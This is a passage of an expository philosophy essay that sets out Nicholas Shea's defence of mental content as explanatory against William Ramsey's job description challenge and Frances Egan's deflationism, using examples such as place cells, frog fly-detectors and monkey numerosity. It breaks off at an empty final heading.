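# Nicholas Shea on whether mental content explains anything: his answers to William Ramsey and Frances Egan

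## What do Ramsey and Egan ask of anyone who says the brain represents?

Cognitive scientists usually explain what people and other animals do by saying that something in the brain represents the world. For example, a rat finds food in the north corner of a box. When it is put back the next day through a different door, it heads for the north corner by a route it has never run before. The standard explanation is that the rat's brain represents where the food is, and that this representation steers the rat there. If an experimenter has moved the food overnight, the rat goes to the wrong place, and scientists explain the error by saying that the representation was incorrect.

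A representation, in this sense, is a physical state that is about something and can be correct or incorrect. Its content is what it is about, or the condition under which it is correct (here, that there is food in the north corner). Its vehicle is the physical state that carries the content, which we can identify without mentioning food or corners. In the rat, the vehicle might be a pattern of firing in the hippocampus, a brain structure where many cells fire only when the animal is in one place.

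Neurons respond to voltage and chemistry. A cell fires because enough neurotransmitter has reached it, and the same neurotransmitter would make it fire even if there had never been any food. So it seems that someone with enough patience could trace the whole causal chain, from the light on the rat's retina to the muscles in its legs, without mentioning what anything represents. It is then unclear what content adds to the explanation. Many theories of content make this problem worse because they locate content in relations between brain and world, or in the evolutionary past, and it is hard to see how either could affect a neuron.

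The American philosophers William Ramsey and Frances Egan both argue from this puzzle but reach different conclusions. Ramsey concludes that many of the states scientists call representations are not representations. Egan accepts the representational vehicles but treats their content as a useful description that the theorist adds. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) defends content as a real property that improves explanations of behaviour, so he has to answer both of them.

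### Ramsey's job description challenge

Ramsey made his case in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), whose opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, begins with the celestial spheres. Ptolemy's astronomy needed the spheres to explain how the stars stayed in formation as they moved around the Earth. Copernicus held that the stars stay still and the Earth turns, which made the spheres unnecessary, but astronomers went on believing in them. Ramsey thinks that representation, too, has lost its explanatory role in the sciences of the mind, though researchers still appeal to it. He complains that they now use the word so loosely that it means little more than "inner" or "causally relevant" state, and that even a purely mechanical theory of some mental capacity would count as representational, whatever its inventor intended.

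Ramsey's remedy is the job description challenge. A scientist who says that a brain state is a representation must explain what the state does that makes it one, and show that its content matters to how the system uses it. Similarly, suppose a biologist calls an organ a pump but, when questioned, says only that it absorbs a certain chemical. The organ is then a sponge, even though the biologist calls it a pump.

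Ramsey uses a compass to distinguish what gives a state its content from what makes it function as a representation. The needle is about magnetic north because its position depends on magnetic north. But a person could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that anyone navigates by a compass. It functions as a representation because hikers read it to find their way. Philosophers have spent decades on what fixes content, but Ramsey thinks the neglected question of what makes a state function as a representation is more pressing for science. A researcher can have a representational theory before settling where content comes from, but not before explaining how a state serves as a representation.

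The challenge is hard because there is no hiker inside the brain. An account that posits an inner reader who understands the signals still has to explain that reader's understanding. Ramsey thinks Ruth Millikan's theory, on which a representation is something that a "consumer" interprets, comes close to positing such a reader when applied inside the head. But an account that mentions only plain causes may describe something that nobody would recognise as representing. In *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, Ramsey (2016) later proposed treating some apparently rival theories as complementary, one explaining function and another content, and applied the idea to the maps in the animal hippocampus. A rat's cells, for instance, could be said to work as a map because of how the rat uses their arrangement, while the cells' causal history settles which box the map is of.

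Ramsey admits that deciding what counts as "recognisably representational" is a judgement call, guided by the ordinary notion of representation. Some critics see no reason why a scientific term should match the ordinary notion. Ramsey replies with a made-up theory of disease on which "representations" cause most illnesses, but the word refers to viruses and bacteria. Viruses and bacteria do explain illness, but calling them representations adds nothing to the explanation. His reply seems right against theories that merely relabel things as representations, but it helps less with borderline cases, which include most of the interesting ones.

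### Why receptors fail and maps pass

The main notion Ramsey rejects is the receptor, a state said to represent something only because that thing regularly causes it. Neuroscience is full of them. Cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, fire when an edge falls on their patch of the visual field, and textbooks say that they represent edges. Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, reports that by the same reasoning the mechanism that snaps a Venus flytrap shut would represent any object of about the right size, edible or not, because any such object sets it off. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, adds Ramsey's example of the immune system, which reacts reliably to infections although no one supposes that its job is to represent them. If representation is no more than this, the claim that minds represent is, in Ramsey's phrase, a "remarkably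 boring thesis". Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, concludes that receptors are "not a useful theoretical posit of cognitive science".

Ramsey accepts that V1 cells respond to edges and that the response matters to seeing. He denies that "represents an edge" tells us anything beyond "passes on a signal when there is an edge". Fred Dretske had tried to supply what was missing by adding function. On his account, a state represents a condition if it depends on that condition *and* the system came to use it because of that dependence. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, explains clearly why this doesn't persuade Ramsey. A part recruited for its reliability is a reliable relay (the firing pin of a gun meets Dretske's condition), and the correlation still provides the whole explanation.

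Two notions survive. One is the structural representation, a map-like set of states that the system uses because the relations among them mirror relations in the world. Suppose the rat tries out routes on its neural map before it sets off. The map helps because distances and directions on it match those in the box. Unless we say that the map is of the box, we can't explain why consulting it helps the rat get food.

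The other notion of representation that Ramsey accepts is input–output representation. Suppose a program multiplies by repeatedly calling an adding routine. The routine counts as *adding* only if the marks that go in and come out stand for numbers. Grush (2008), in a review of Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered*, explains that anyone who breaks a computation into smaller computations to explain it must therefore treat the symbols passing between the parts as representing values.

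Ramsey finds both notions in classical theories, which treat thought as the manipulation of stored symbols, as in a conventional computer program. He does not find them in connectionist models, which are networks of simple units whose connections change with training. Researchers say that a unit in such a network represents a feature because it responds to that feature, which makes the unit a receptor. They also say that the connections as a whole "tacitly" represent what the network knows how to do. To Ramsey, that only means that the network has certain dispositions, as everything does. In his view, connectionist models are misdescribed, but this doesn't make them false. If they are the future of the field, as he suspects, much of the mind may turn out not to represent anything.

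This last step is the weakest part of the book. Grush points out that kinds of representation do not correspond to kinds of model. Theories of motor control, for example, posit inner models that predict the effects of a movement before the body makes it. These are structural representations by Ramsey's own test, but they occur in systems nothing like a classical program. Sprevak adds that an edge detector usually works as part of a wider inner model of the scene, where its activity can stand in for an edge just as a mark on a map stands in for a town. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argues that the structural notion also applies to systems without minds, including plants, so it is no better a mark of the mental than the receptor notion. These objections weaken Ramsey's sorting of which theories meet his challenge more than they weaken the challenge itself.

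### Egan's position: real vehicles, convenient content

Egan starts from what a computational theory specifies. Her simplest case is a device that adds. One mapping groups the device's physical states into types, called vehicles. A second assigns a number to each vehicle. The device adds if, whenever vehicles assigned *n* and *m* occur, they cause the vehicle assigned *n* + *m*. The vehicles and their causal relations are as real as genes. The numbers are a way of describing them, and Egan calls this kind of description mathematical content.

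In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), Egan applied this to David Marr's 1982 theory of early vision. Marr's edge detector takes in an array of light intensities, one for each point of the retinal image, and computes a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian, written ∇²G ∗ I. The Gaussian G blurs the image I slightly to remove noise. The Laplacian ∇² then takes second derivatives, which roughly measure how fast the rate of change in intensity is changing.

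The row of brightness values 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50 shows why that is useful. The steps between neighbours are 0, 10, 20, 10, 0, and the differences between those steps are +10, +10, −10, −10. The sign changes between the 20 and the 40, where the brightness climbs most steeply. Marr called this a zero-crossing. When zero-crossings line up at several degrees of blur, the system builds a structure that Marr labelled EDGE.

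What Egan calls the theory proper specifies the function, the steps that compute it and the structures involved, together with some general facts about the animal's surroundings. In our world, for example, steep changes of brightness that coincide at different scales usually come from the boundaries of objects, or from changes in surface or lighting. Those facts explain why computing this function helps an animal to see. For Egan, the theory proper doesn't need the further claim that EDGE represents an edge. That claim ascribes *cognitive content*, and it belongs to a gloss on the theory, which reminds readers how the mathematics relates to vision.

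Egan's main reason is that one mechanism can have different contents in different settings. The same filter could sit in an auditory system and compute the same function over sound. On a planet where light behaves differently, an identical visual mechanism could track shadows instead of edges, and animals there could use the shadows to get about. In her story, a publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the author has to say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category covering both edges and shadows. Sales fall because readers on each planet now need an appendix to find out how their own animals see, even though the mechanism is the same on both.

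Even error depends on the gloss. In dim light a shadow may trigger EDGE, and we say that the system has misrepresented the shadow as an edge, though the filter has computed its function correctly. The system has failed only at the task we were interested in, seeing what is where.

Theorists' interests can also guide their choice between contents on a single planet. A frog's brain goes into a certain state when a fly passes, and its tongue shoots out. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan says that a theorist studying the frog's place in its environment will probably say the state represents a fly, while one studying how its visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing". On her view, which is a form of deflationism about content, there is no further fact about which of them is right.

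In the same paper, Egan goes through Ramsey's requirements one by one. She rejects the demand that content be causally relevant, saying that "content doesn't causally explain anything". Connectionism doesn't worry her, because she counts a pattern of activation as a representation once it has a causal role in the capacity and the theorist's gloss assigns it a content. She answers the charge that she has explained representation away by saying that good reductions always look like that. Biochemistry left no room for a special vital force, and nobody concludes that it failed to explain life. This is a fair point about reduction, but the analogy rather obscures a problem with her view, which is that a vehicle is more than a mere relay because of something the theorist does.

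### Realism against deflationism

Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) extends the view to everyday talk of beliefs and to perception. Egan's Brains Blog precis of the book summarizes the view in three claims: no special relation ties a mental state to what it is about, the same kind of state might have had another content or none, and attributing content always serves some practical purpose. One reader objected online that the theorist begins with a capacity already described in terms of content, such as catching prey, so content comes first and is not optional. Egan agreed about the starting point but denied that this content carries over into the finished explanation.

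Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, press the point further, arguing that experimenters find vehicles by looking for neural signals that correlate with whatever they take the content to be. They then revise vehicle and content together, sometimes deciding that the timing of spikes matters rather than their rate. If finding the vehicles depends so heavily on content, it is odd to be a realist about vehicles and leave content outside the theory. This is a serious difficulty for Egan's view as a description of scientific practice. It is less clearly a difficulty for her claim about finished explanations, and Mace and Roskies allow that a completed theory might do without content.

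Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, objects that deflationary views have no stable middle ground, because they either fail to capture what scientists do or collapse into realism or into eliminativism, the view that there are no representations. Some glosses of the frog's brain state are plainly bad, such as the claim that it represents the stock market. If facts about the frog and its pond make these glosses bad, those facts begin to look like the real basis of content. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, sides with Ramsey, arguing that our inability to say exactly what the frog's neurons represent does not show that they represent nothing, and that a state may mean something in this system even if it would have meant something else in another. An aneroid barometer, for example, can serve as an altimeter or as a tyre gauge, depending on where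 someone installs it. Egan accepts that the world rules out most glosses, but claims that it never narrows them down to one.

Ramsey and Egan can agree on every causal fact about a single edge-detecting cell and still disagree about whether to call it a representation. Ramsey would not, because nothing the cell does makes it one, and he wants to keep the term meaningful for systems that really do use an inner map. Egan would allow the term wherever it helps, because she thinks the science never needed content to be real. A realist must therefore show Ramsey what a state does that makes it a representation. To meet Egan's harder demand, the realist must find something that content explains and that the vehicles, together with the facts about how they correlate with the world, do not.

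## How does content explain more than a causal chain does, on Shea's account?

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) accepts that a realist has to show what content contributes to explanation. He requires any theory of content to show why explanations of behaviour are better when they cite content, and he calls this requirement his desideratum. Philosophers have more often tested theories of content against their intuitions about what a state represents, but Shea sees no reason to trust intuitions about what a patch of cortex represents.

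Shea thinks an explanation that cites content is worth using if it is better or clearer than its rivals. Daniel Dennett and others have asked for more, that content explain something nothing else could, but Shea thinks this is too strong. He could hardly demand that himself, because he believes in real vehicles, and wherever there are vehicles there is in principle a complete account of how they affect one another. His example is Moniac, a machine that models the British economy with water. The levels in its tanks represent national income, imports and tax, but they affect one another only through the physics of water and pipes.

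To add anything, content has to explain more than what Shea calls a factorized explanation. This kind of explanation splits an animal's interaction with its surroundings into three causal steps: the world affects the animal's sense organs, changes there lead through other internal changes to a movement, and the movement changes the world. Content appears in none of these steps. Shea expects content to explain how an animal brings about results in the world, such as getting to food on the far side of a maze, rather than why one neuron makes another fire.

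### What gives a state its content

Shea explains content in terms of a task and a relation to the world that helps a system perform it. A task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in a range of relevant surroundings. A squirrel that gets the nuts despite wind, a thin branch and a "squirrel-proof" collar does so robustly. The inputs have to differ in kind, so a mechanism that responds to warmth and to light has two inputs, but one that responds at 20°C and at 19.5°C has only one.

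Robustness alone doesn't determine what counts as failure. Suppose an earthquake in a workshop throws together a device that always rolls to the same spot on the bench. If a knock then makes it roll to a different spot, we can't say whether it has failed or has a new destination. But if there is a charger at the old spot, and the device is still running only because it recharged there, missing the spot is a failure. So Shea also requires that natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to the organism's survival has stabilised the outcome, or that someone designed the system to produce it.

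An exploitable relation is a link between an internal state and the world that a system can use to perform its task. It may be a structural correspondence, as on the rat's inner map, or a correlation. For a correlation, the state *F* must either raise the probability of a condition *G*, so that P(*G* | *F*) > P(*G*), or lower it, and must do so for the same reason throughout the relevant region. Suppose a certain green is a sign of bacteria on meat and, by coincidence, of a plant toxin on leaves. Someone who fell ill from the meat and now avoids the leaves is right by luck, because the two correlations are unrelated.

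Any state correlates with many things, so Shea needs a way to choose among them. Inside his device on the bench, a level *r* rises with the device's position along a line, and another level *t* is set to the charger's position. A third level, δ, equals *t* − *r* and drives the wheels. When the charger is at 10 and the device is at 4, δ is 6 and the device rolls forward. When the device is at 13, δ is −3 and it rolls back. When it is at 10, δ is 0 and it stops.

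If the light fades steadily along the bench, *r* correlates with brightness as well as with position. But brightness helps to explain how the device finds the charger only if we add that brightness correlates with position, while position helps to explain it without that extra step. Shea calls a correlation unmediated explanatory information, or UE information, if it explains the performance of a task function without relying on a further correlation. He thinks it is an objective matter which correlations do this. On his theory, a state that carries UE information about a condition represents that condition, so *r* represents where the device is and δ represents how far it has to go.

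Shea calls the theory varitel semantics because its ingredients vary. He combines two kinds of relation with four sources of function (selection, learning, survival and design) to get eight sufficient conditions for content, and he doesn't try to merge them into a single definition.

The same account applies to the brain of a trained monkey. Experimenters reward the monkey for choosing whichever of two buckets holds more objects. In one part of its parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, some activity rises with the number of objects on one side, and other activity rises with the number on the other. The monkey reaches for the side whose corresponding activity is greater. Training has made choosing the bucket with more objects a task function, and the monkey performs it in four steps: it picks out the objects on each side, totals them, compares the totals and chooses the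 larger. The firing of its neurons counts as these particular steps because each neural state correlates with the quantity that the step requires.

Suppose there are twelve objects on the left and eight on the right. If the monkey represents both numbers correctly, it reaches left and gets its reward, and the correct representations explain its success. Now suppose a burst of noise lowers the activity for the left side to the level that usually goes with six. The monkey reaches right and gets nothing, because it has represented twelve objects as six. We could use a record of its neurons firing to explain why the arm went right, but not to explain that this was a mistake or why it was this mistake. Content also helps to predict how errors spread. A wrong total will disrupt the comparison that depends on it, but a fault in the comparison won't change the totals, at least where processing runs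 in one direction.

### Rifles, bacteria and bridging

We can easily describe a process in terms of content without the content explaining anything. Shea takes his example from Ramsey. A finger pulls the trigger of a gun, the firing pin shoots forward, the charge ignites and the bullet leaves the barrel. Someone could say that the moving pin represents that the finger has pulled the trigger, and that it instructs the cartridge to fire. But this account would only relabel the steps of the factorized explanation.

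Shea says the same of magnetotactic bacteria, which philosophers have discussed since Dretske wrote about them in the 1980s. As philosophers usually describe them, each contains a tiny magnet that lines the cell up with the Earth's magnetic field, so that it swims towards water without oxygen, where it thrives. Even dead bacteria line up with a field. Natural selection has stabilised the outcome of reaching oxygen-free water, but the bacterium has one input and one way of responding to it. The outcome therefore isn't robust in Shea's sense, and he concludes that the magnet represents nothing.

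The monkey is different because of what Shea calls bridging. The activity in its parietal cortex correlates with the number of items, whether the monkey sees them scattered or bunched together or hears them as a series of sounds. These patterns of stimulation have little in common at the eye and ear, but the number of things out in the world is the same. Bridging also occurs on the output side, since the monkey can use many different movements to put its hand on the fuller bucket. A factorized explanation has to list each pattern of stimulation and each movement separately, so it misses the regularity that connects them.

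Shea compares this to watching a teenager play a game on a phone when you can't see the screen. The thumb movements seem random, but they make sense once you can see the character on the screen. Shea borrows Dennett's phrase "real pattern" for this regularity because it is there whether or not anyone is watching.

Because it connects the inside of the animal to the world outside, content has a clear advantage over an explanation that keeps the two apart. Its advantage is less clear over an explanation that mentions the correlation between neurons and numbers, and the training that made it useful, without using the word "content". Shea answers that an explanation which takes correlations, training and robustness one at a time becomes very complicated and leaves out the fact that they tend to occur together. Selection and learning favour outcomes that an animal can produce robustly, and a good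 way to produce them robustly is to keep track of the surroundings with internal states. So when scientists find one of these features, they can expect the others. By contrast, learning that something is a physical object weighing under ten kilograms tells us almost nothing else about it. Shea thinks a critic who accepts that the features form a natural group, and objects only to calling it representation, has conceded everything that matters.

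### Relevant, but is it a cause?

Shea claims that the content of the monkey's brain state is relevant to explaining its behaviour, but he stays neutral on whether that content also causes its arm to move. He relies on a distinction drawn by Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. A square peg won't go into a round hole of the same area, and its squareness explains why. Yet on Jackson and Pettit's view, the wood at particular points of contact is what stops the peg. Squareness guarantees that the wood will obstruct the peg somewhere. They call this a program explanation. Shea thinks content explains behaviour in the same way, because we can use it to describe what the many possible chains of neural events leading to the right bucket have in common.

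Shea doesn't concede that content is causally idle. If content has no causal power because neurons do the causing, then by the same reasoning neurons have none because molecules do, and so on down to fundamental physics, where there may be no causation at all. It might be better to allow causes at several levels. But content raises further difficulties because it depends partly on history, such as last month's training, and because Shea ties it to the kinds of effect it is supposed to explain. To call content a cause, he would have to show that it supports the right claims about what would happen under interventions, and he leaves open whether it does. So he could grant Egan's remark that content doesn't cause behaviour and still deny that content is only a gloss.

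Calder and Lee, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a review of the book, don't think this is enough for the robust realism Shea wants. They would like him to defend the step from "content is useful in explanations" to "content is real". Their doubt gives little reason to deny that the property Shea defines is real, because correlations and training histories exist whether or not they are useful to anyone. It matters more for whether this property deserves to be called content, a question much like Ramsey's.

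### Does this answer Ramsey?

Ramsey objected that Dretske's conditions let in mere relays, such as the firing pin. Shea replies that his own conditions are stricter, and this reply works against the original examples. His conditions exclude the pin, and they also exclude a plant root that grows towards water by following the moisture next to it, since the root reacts only to what is already touching it.

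It is harder to say whether Shea meets the job description challenge as a whole. Unlike Ramsey, Shea declines to separate what a state is about from what makes it function as a representation. He means his conditions to settle both, so readers have to look there for the job a representation does.

Shea considers a flower that closes at night. If it closes only because the temperature falls, he says, closing is not a task function and there is no representation. He then supposes that the flower is also sensitive to light, which he thinks is more biologically realistic. With two ways of detecting nightfall, closing becomes a very simple task function, and Shea says that processes inside the plant could well represent the time of day and direct the flower to close.

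John Krakauer, who studies the control of movement, later objected that Shea's account applies to systems too simple to have real representations. He mentioned the pithed frog, whose brain an experimenter has destroyed. It can still wipe an irritant off many parts of its body, and with more than one limb. In a reply to critics with the same title as his book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2021) allows that the wiping is probably robust. But he says the frog represents nothing if the wiping is produced by a set of separate reflexes, each running straight from skin to muscle. By the same reasoning, a plant in which cold and darkness closed the flower through separate pathways would just contain two relays. It would have a representation only if both cues acted through a shared internal state that correlates with nightfall, such as the level of a chemical.

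Even then, it isn't obvious that the chemical does a representational job. It lets us say that the flower closes at nightfall, instead of when it gets cold or dark. That is a real gain in generality, but a small one, because it replaces just two alternatives with one term. The plant uses the chemical only to close the flower, and Ramsey could fairly call it a relay with two inputs, like the firing pin of a rifle with two triggers, which few people would say represents the shooter's wishes.

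The monkey makes a much better case, partly because it has more inputs, but also because its brain compares one state with another. This counts as comparing *numbers* only if the states stand for numbers, which is very close to the input–output representation that Ramsey himself accepts. So the way several states work together in the monkey, rather than bridging, should persuade Ramsey. Shea does require that internal states carry out an algorithm, but his treatment of the plant suggests that very little processing is enough.

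The plant would not trouble Shea. He never set out to match the ordinary notion of representation, and he tells Krakauer that representations "are not posited, they are discovered". We can explain why dark moths are common in a dark forest by saying that birds eat the pale ones, without mentioning natural selection, but natural selection is still happening. In Shea's view, a simple system can likewise have representations even when we gain almost nothing by citing them. This is consistent, but it weakens his case against Ramsey, because he argued for content on the grounds that it improves explanations and now attributes it to systems where it hardly does so.

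### Is success the right thing to explain?

Robert Rupert doubts that Shea has chosen the right thing to explain. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a commentary that shares the title of Shea's book, Rupert (2021) argues that cognitive scientists try to explain departures from the null hypothesis, rather than success and failure as such. The null hypothesis is the assumption that two things they measure are unrelated. If people read a page and later answer questions about it, the null hypothesis predicts no connection between the page and their answers. Psychologists find a connection and look for the mechanism behind it. A parent may call the result a good or bad mark, but in Rupert's view that judgment is no more a part of the science than the badness of hurricanes is a part of meteorology.

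Much of what psychologists study doesn't look like success or failure. People who have just seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to list furniture. People throw a broken can-opener across the room, refuse to eat fudge in the shape of faeces, and doodle on their notebooks. Psychologists also want to know why one deluded patient believes that he is a great man and another that he is dead. Rupert expects explanations of many such cases to cite representations. Calling these actions successful relative to the person's goals would assume that the goals already have content, which is what Shea's theory is supposed to explain.

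Rupert's alternative is statistical. Suppose a unit in a person's brain has tended to become active when Pat walks in. A psychologist can measure how strong that link has been and how much it helps predict whether the person greets Pat today. Learning, evolution and past contact with Pat might each account for part of the variation, and the psychologist doesn't have to decide whether the greeting was a success.

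In his reply, Shea concedes that much work in cognitive science doesn't explicitly aim to explain success and failure. But he says Rupert is asking which kinds of behaviour the science covers, while he is asking which of them count as successes that correct representation could explain. He needs an answer because representations can be *incorrect*, and an incorrect representation typically explains something going wrong. He doesn't use "success" as praise, so stabbing someone in the heart can count as one. He also replies that every science studies how things vary together, so a theory stated in statistical terms still has to say what is special about representation.

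Shea also answers some of the examples. He says delusions disrupt people's lives partly because they misrepresent the world, and he attributes priming to the vehicles rather than to their content. The answer about priming is convincing, at least for "stamp" and "lamp", which sound alike. The answer about delusions explains why the patients' lives go badly, but Rupert also wanted to know why one man thinks he is great and the other thinks he is dead. Delusions are also usually taken to be beliefs, which Shea's theory leaves out. The doodles are even harder to explain, because it is hard to name an outcome that they reliably produce and that learning or evolution has favoured.

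## Is content only a convenient description, as Egan replies?

In 2020 the journal *Mind & Language* published Egan's review of Shea's book, with his reply. In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) agrees that task functions and exploitable relations are real and help to explain how animals succeed. But she argues that Shea can't derive a definite content from these facts without relying on theorists' preferences, and that cognitive science could do without content.

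### Flies, specks and food

When a certain cell in a frog fires, it sets off the frog's tongue. In the frog's pond, this firing correlates with flies, with small dark moving things and with nutritious flying objects. These are different candidate contents because each would make different firings incorrect. If a child flicks a black bead past the frog and the cell fires, the firing is correct if it represents a small dark moving thing and incorrect if it represents a fly. A realist has to explain what makes one of these the content rather than the others.

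In his book, Shea applied his test for UE information. The correlation with small dark things explains why frogs evolved this mechanism only if we add that most small dark things in the pond are nutritious. Shea calls that explanation mediated. An explanation that cites the correlation with nutritious flying objects needs no such addition, so it is unmediated.

Egan replies that it is objectively true that flies make the cell fire, that small dark moving things do, and that nutritious flying objects do. She thinks the last statement seems more direct only because we have already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. Shea had written that the explanation citing small dark things would be "opaque" without the extra fact. But what counts as opaque depends on the reader, so Egan concludes that he has built a preference for transparent explanations into his theory, and a theory meant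 to show that content is a natural property can't depend on such a preference.

Shea answers that his test concerns what stabilised the behaviour, not what makes the cell fire. What matters is what happened after the tongue came out that kept such frogs alive and breeding, and the blackness of what the frog swallowed did not help feed it. Similarly, the volume of a bag of apples correlates with its mass, but only the mass moves the scales. Shea allows that an explanation citing the real cause is usually easier to follow, but calls this a side effect. Long texts are also harder to explain than short ones, but a text is long because of its word count, not because it is hard to explain.

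Shea's example of a rat in a maze separates these causes more clearly. The rat is at location L when it sees food somewhere else. Its brain works out a route and it sets off. It has made this run before and found food, so learning has strengthened both the calculation and the run. A place cell, R, fires at the start, and its firing correlates with three conditions:

- C1: the rat is at L.
- C2: the rat is somewhere with a little black dot on the floor.
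- C3: the rat is somewhere from which certain visible features appear at certain angles to one another.

The run ends at food because it starts from L. The same run would still end at food if we wiped away the dot, but it might end at a wall if we painted a dot in another corner and started the rat there. C3 is a more plausible candidate than the dot, since the view from L may well be what makes R fire, but the view only helps the brain keep track of where the rat is, and the rat's location determines whether the run reaches food. So R represents being at L. I think this answers the charge about transparency well, because the dot would play no part in getting the rat to food whether or not anyone wanted an explanation.

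Most states in a brain contribute to successful behaviour only indirectly. Shea describes an animal that has learned to reach according to which way an object is moving. Some states in its brain correlate with the colour of surfaces and others with motion in small patches of the scene. The brain combines them into a state R that correlates with C, the direction in which the whole object is moving. The object's direction explains why the animal's reaches succeeded. Its colour only helps explain why R is a guide to direction, that is, why P(*C* | *R*) > P(*C*). Shea therefore assigns contents to the whole set of states together. The conditions they represent must combine in the world to make C likely, in a way that matches how the states combine in the brain to produce R. Few assignments will meet this requirement, so a network of states narrows the possible contents much more than a single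 cell in a frog does.

### Do the causal facts settle it?

Shea concedes that some questions about content remain unsettled. He can't say whether the frog's cell represents a fly or a flying nutritious object. In the book, he adds that "fly" might cover one order of insects or any flying invertebrate, and he settles for "flyish". This doesn't worry him, because he sees no reason to expect such a simple mechanism to support finer distinctions.

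A realist can accept some vagueness in content, but it is odd that Shea's test leaves this choice open. A fly with no nutrients would not benefit the frog, so the test should favour "nutritious" over "fly" for the same reason that it favours "fly" over "black". The same reasoning would lead to proteins and fats, and would remove "flying" too. Shea stops earlier because he thinks good causal explanations capture general patterns and leave out detail. He offers no general theory of causal explanation, though, so Egan can still ask who decides how much detail is enough. Shea can fall back on the reply that if causal explanation always depends partly on our interests, content is no less objective than the properties other sciences study, which may be all that a realist about cognitive science needs.

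Egan has a better argument than the one about transparency. The philosopher Karen Neander holds that certain cells in a toad's brain represent a moving wormlike stimulus, because they fire at anything that moves like a worm, edible or not, but not at food that doesn't. Orlandi reports that Egan, in her 2025 book, compares Neander's answer with Shea's "nutritious flying object" and says neither is strictly correct. Shea's answer suits someone who wants to know how the mechanism evolved, and Neander's suits someone who wants to know how it works now. Egan can accept that the causes of survival are objective without having to prefer Shea's answer, since the causes of firing are objective too.

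Shea prefers the causes of survival because he wants correct representation to explain success and incorrect representation to explain failure. On Neander's theory, a toad that snaps at a moving strip of card has correctly detected a wormlike stimulus, yet it goes hungry, so the content she assigns doesn't explain the failure. Shea did choose his theory for an explanatory purpose, but chemists also had a purpose when they chose to sort atoms by their number of protons, and which atoms are gold still isn't a matter of taste. If another purpose calls for Neander's sorting, it may pick out a second property that is just as real. Egan's example would then show that "content" is ambiguous, not that theorists supply content.

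Shea's choice has some strange results. He discusses Paul Pietroski's story of the kimus, imaginary creatures that like the red of the setting sun and so climb a hill at dusk, which keeps them away from the snorfs that hunt in the valleys. No living kimu has ever met a snorf or could recognise one. Shea accepts that if kimus are as simple as his other examples, they represent the direction that is free of snorfs. He is consistent in giving little weight to intuitions about such cases, but many people would rather say that the kimus represent red.

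Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, looks for an objective limit on content in what the rest of the brain can recover from a signal. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the cells it feeds respond to any rate above 50 just as they do to 50. An experimenter with an electrode could use the firing rate to tell the colours apart, but the animal could not. Heemskerk therefore excludes the difference between green and blue from the neuron's content, and this exclusion doesn't depend on anyone's interests. But Heemskerk also thinks a toad may be able to decode only little black dots, even if the presence of flies makes it more likely to feed. This is a problem for Shea, who says that a frog can represent flies without being able to tell them from other little black things. Both appeal to objective facts, but until realists agree on which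 facts fix content, they can't answer Egan just by saying that objective facts fix it.

### Saying it all without content

Even if Shea could fix a single content for each state, Egan thinks the science wouldn't need it. Egan agrees that bridging reveals a pattern which a factorized explanation misses, but says we can describe that pattern by naming the brain state and what it correlates with. Once we have said that some activity in the monkey's brain rises with the number of objects, it is convenient to add that the activity *represents* the number, but Egan thinks this explains nothing more.

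Shea had already answered critics who cite correlations, learning and robustness one at a time. He thinks a critic who accepts that these form a natural package, but refuses to call it representation, is disagreeing only about a label.

Egan says that Shea describes the package and its role in explanation very well, but she denies that she objects only to the label and that their disagreement is a "mere verbal dispute". She argues that the package explains success and occasional failure, and that content isn't one of the things in it. When Shea writes that psychological theories link representations with one another, she says he is entitled to mean only that they link vehicles, because otherwise he assumes what he has to prove. She also turns his charge of quarrelling over a word against anyone who accepts her vehicles but says they aren't really representational because their content is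 only a gloss.

Shea replies that Egan's account is incomplete. She calls content shorthand for robust correlations, which can help to explain how a rat reaches food from many starting points, but not why reaching food counts as a success. The rat leaves its scent along the corridor just as reliably on the same run, and the same place cells help to explain why the scent is where it is. Reaching food is the success because food reinforced the run.

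This is right, but Egan can add the history of learning, which is also a causal process. She could say that R correlates with being at L, that runs from L led to food, and that food strengthened the habit. If R one day fires in the wrong place and the rat runs into a wall, she could say that the condition that made earlier runs succeed was missing. That explains the failure without mentioning content. But she has also said that the condition under which R's firing leads to success didn't hold, and on Shea's theory that is what it is for R to be incorrect. So her explanation doesn't show that R has no content, just as explaining a puddle in terms of H₂O doesn't show that it contains no water.

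So even when both sides accept the same causal facts, they disagree about whether those facts determine when a state is correct or the theorist has to choose. If the facts determine it, Egan's fuller explanation already includes content without calling it that. Otherwise, the theorist adds something to the facts. The argument that science can do without content therefore depends mostly on the argument about the frog. In *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan describes the issue in much the same way, as whether objective facts fully determine content or the theorist's goals also play a part.

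Egan was answering the objection from Mace and Roskies that neuroscientists can't find the vehicles without first assuming what those vehicles represent. She says that the stimulus features an experimenter measures are "objective determinants of content, not content itself". A researcher may begin by supposing that some cells represent edges, then find out exactly what sets them off and revise the description. This is a fair account of how a guess about content can serve as a placeholder during discovery and then be discarded. But Egan also says that the relation between the cells and the measured feature is an essential part of the theory. The gloss then adds much less than the word suggests, because the theorist only chooses among the contents that the relation leaves open.

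Egan also keeps content out of the theory so that it can hold on both of the planets in her textbook story. Shea had answered in the book that a system's surroundings are as much a property of it as its wiring. Egan is right about a theory of Marr's edge filter, which can cover both planets, but Shea is right about a theory of how animals on Earth avoid bumping into things, because that theory has to mention the edges of objects.

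### Face cells and a logic gate

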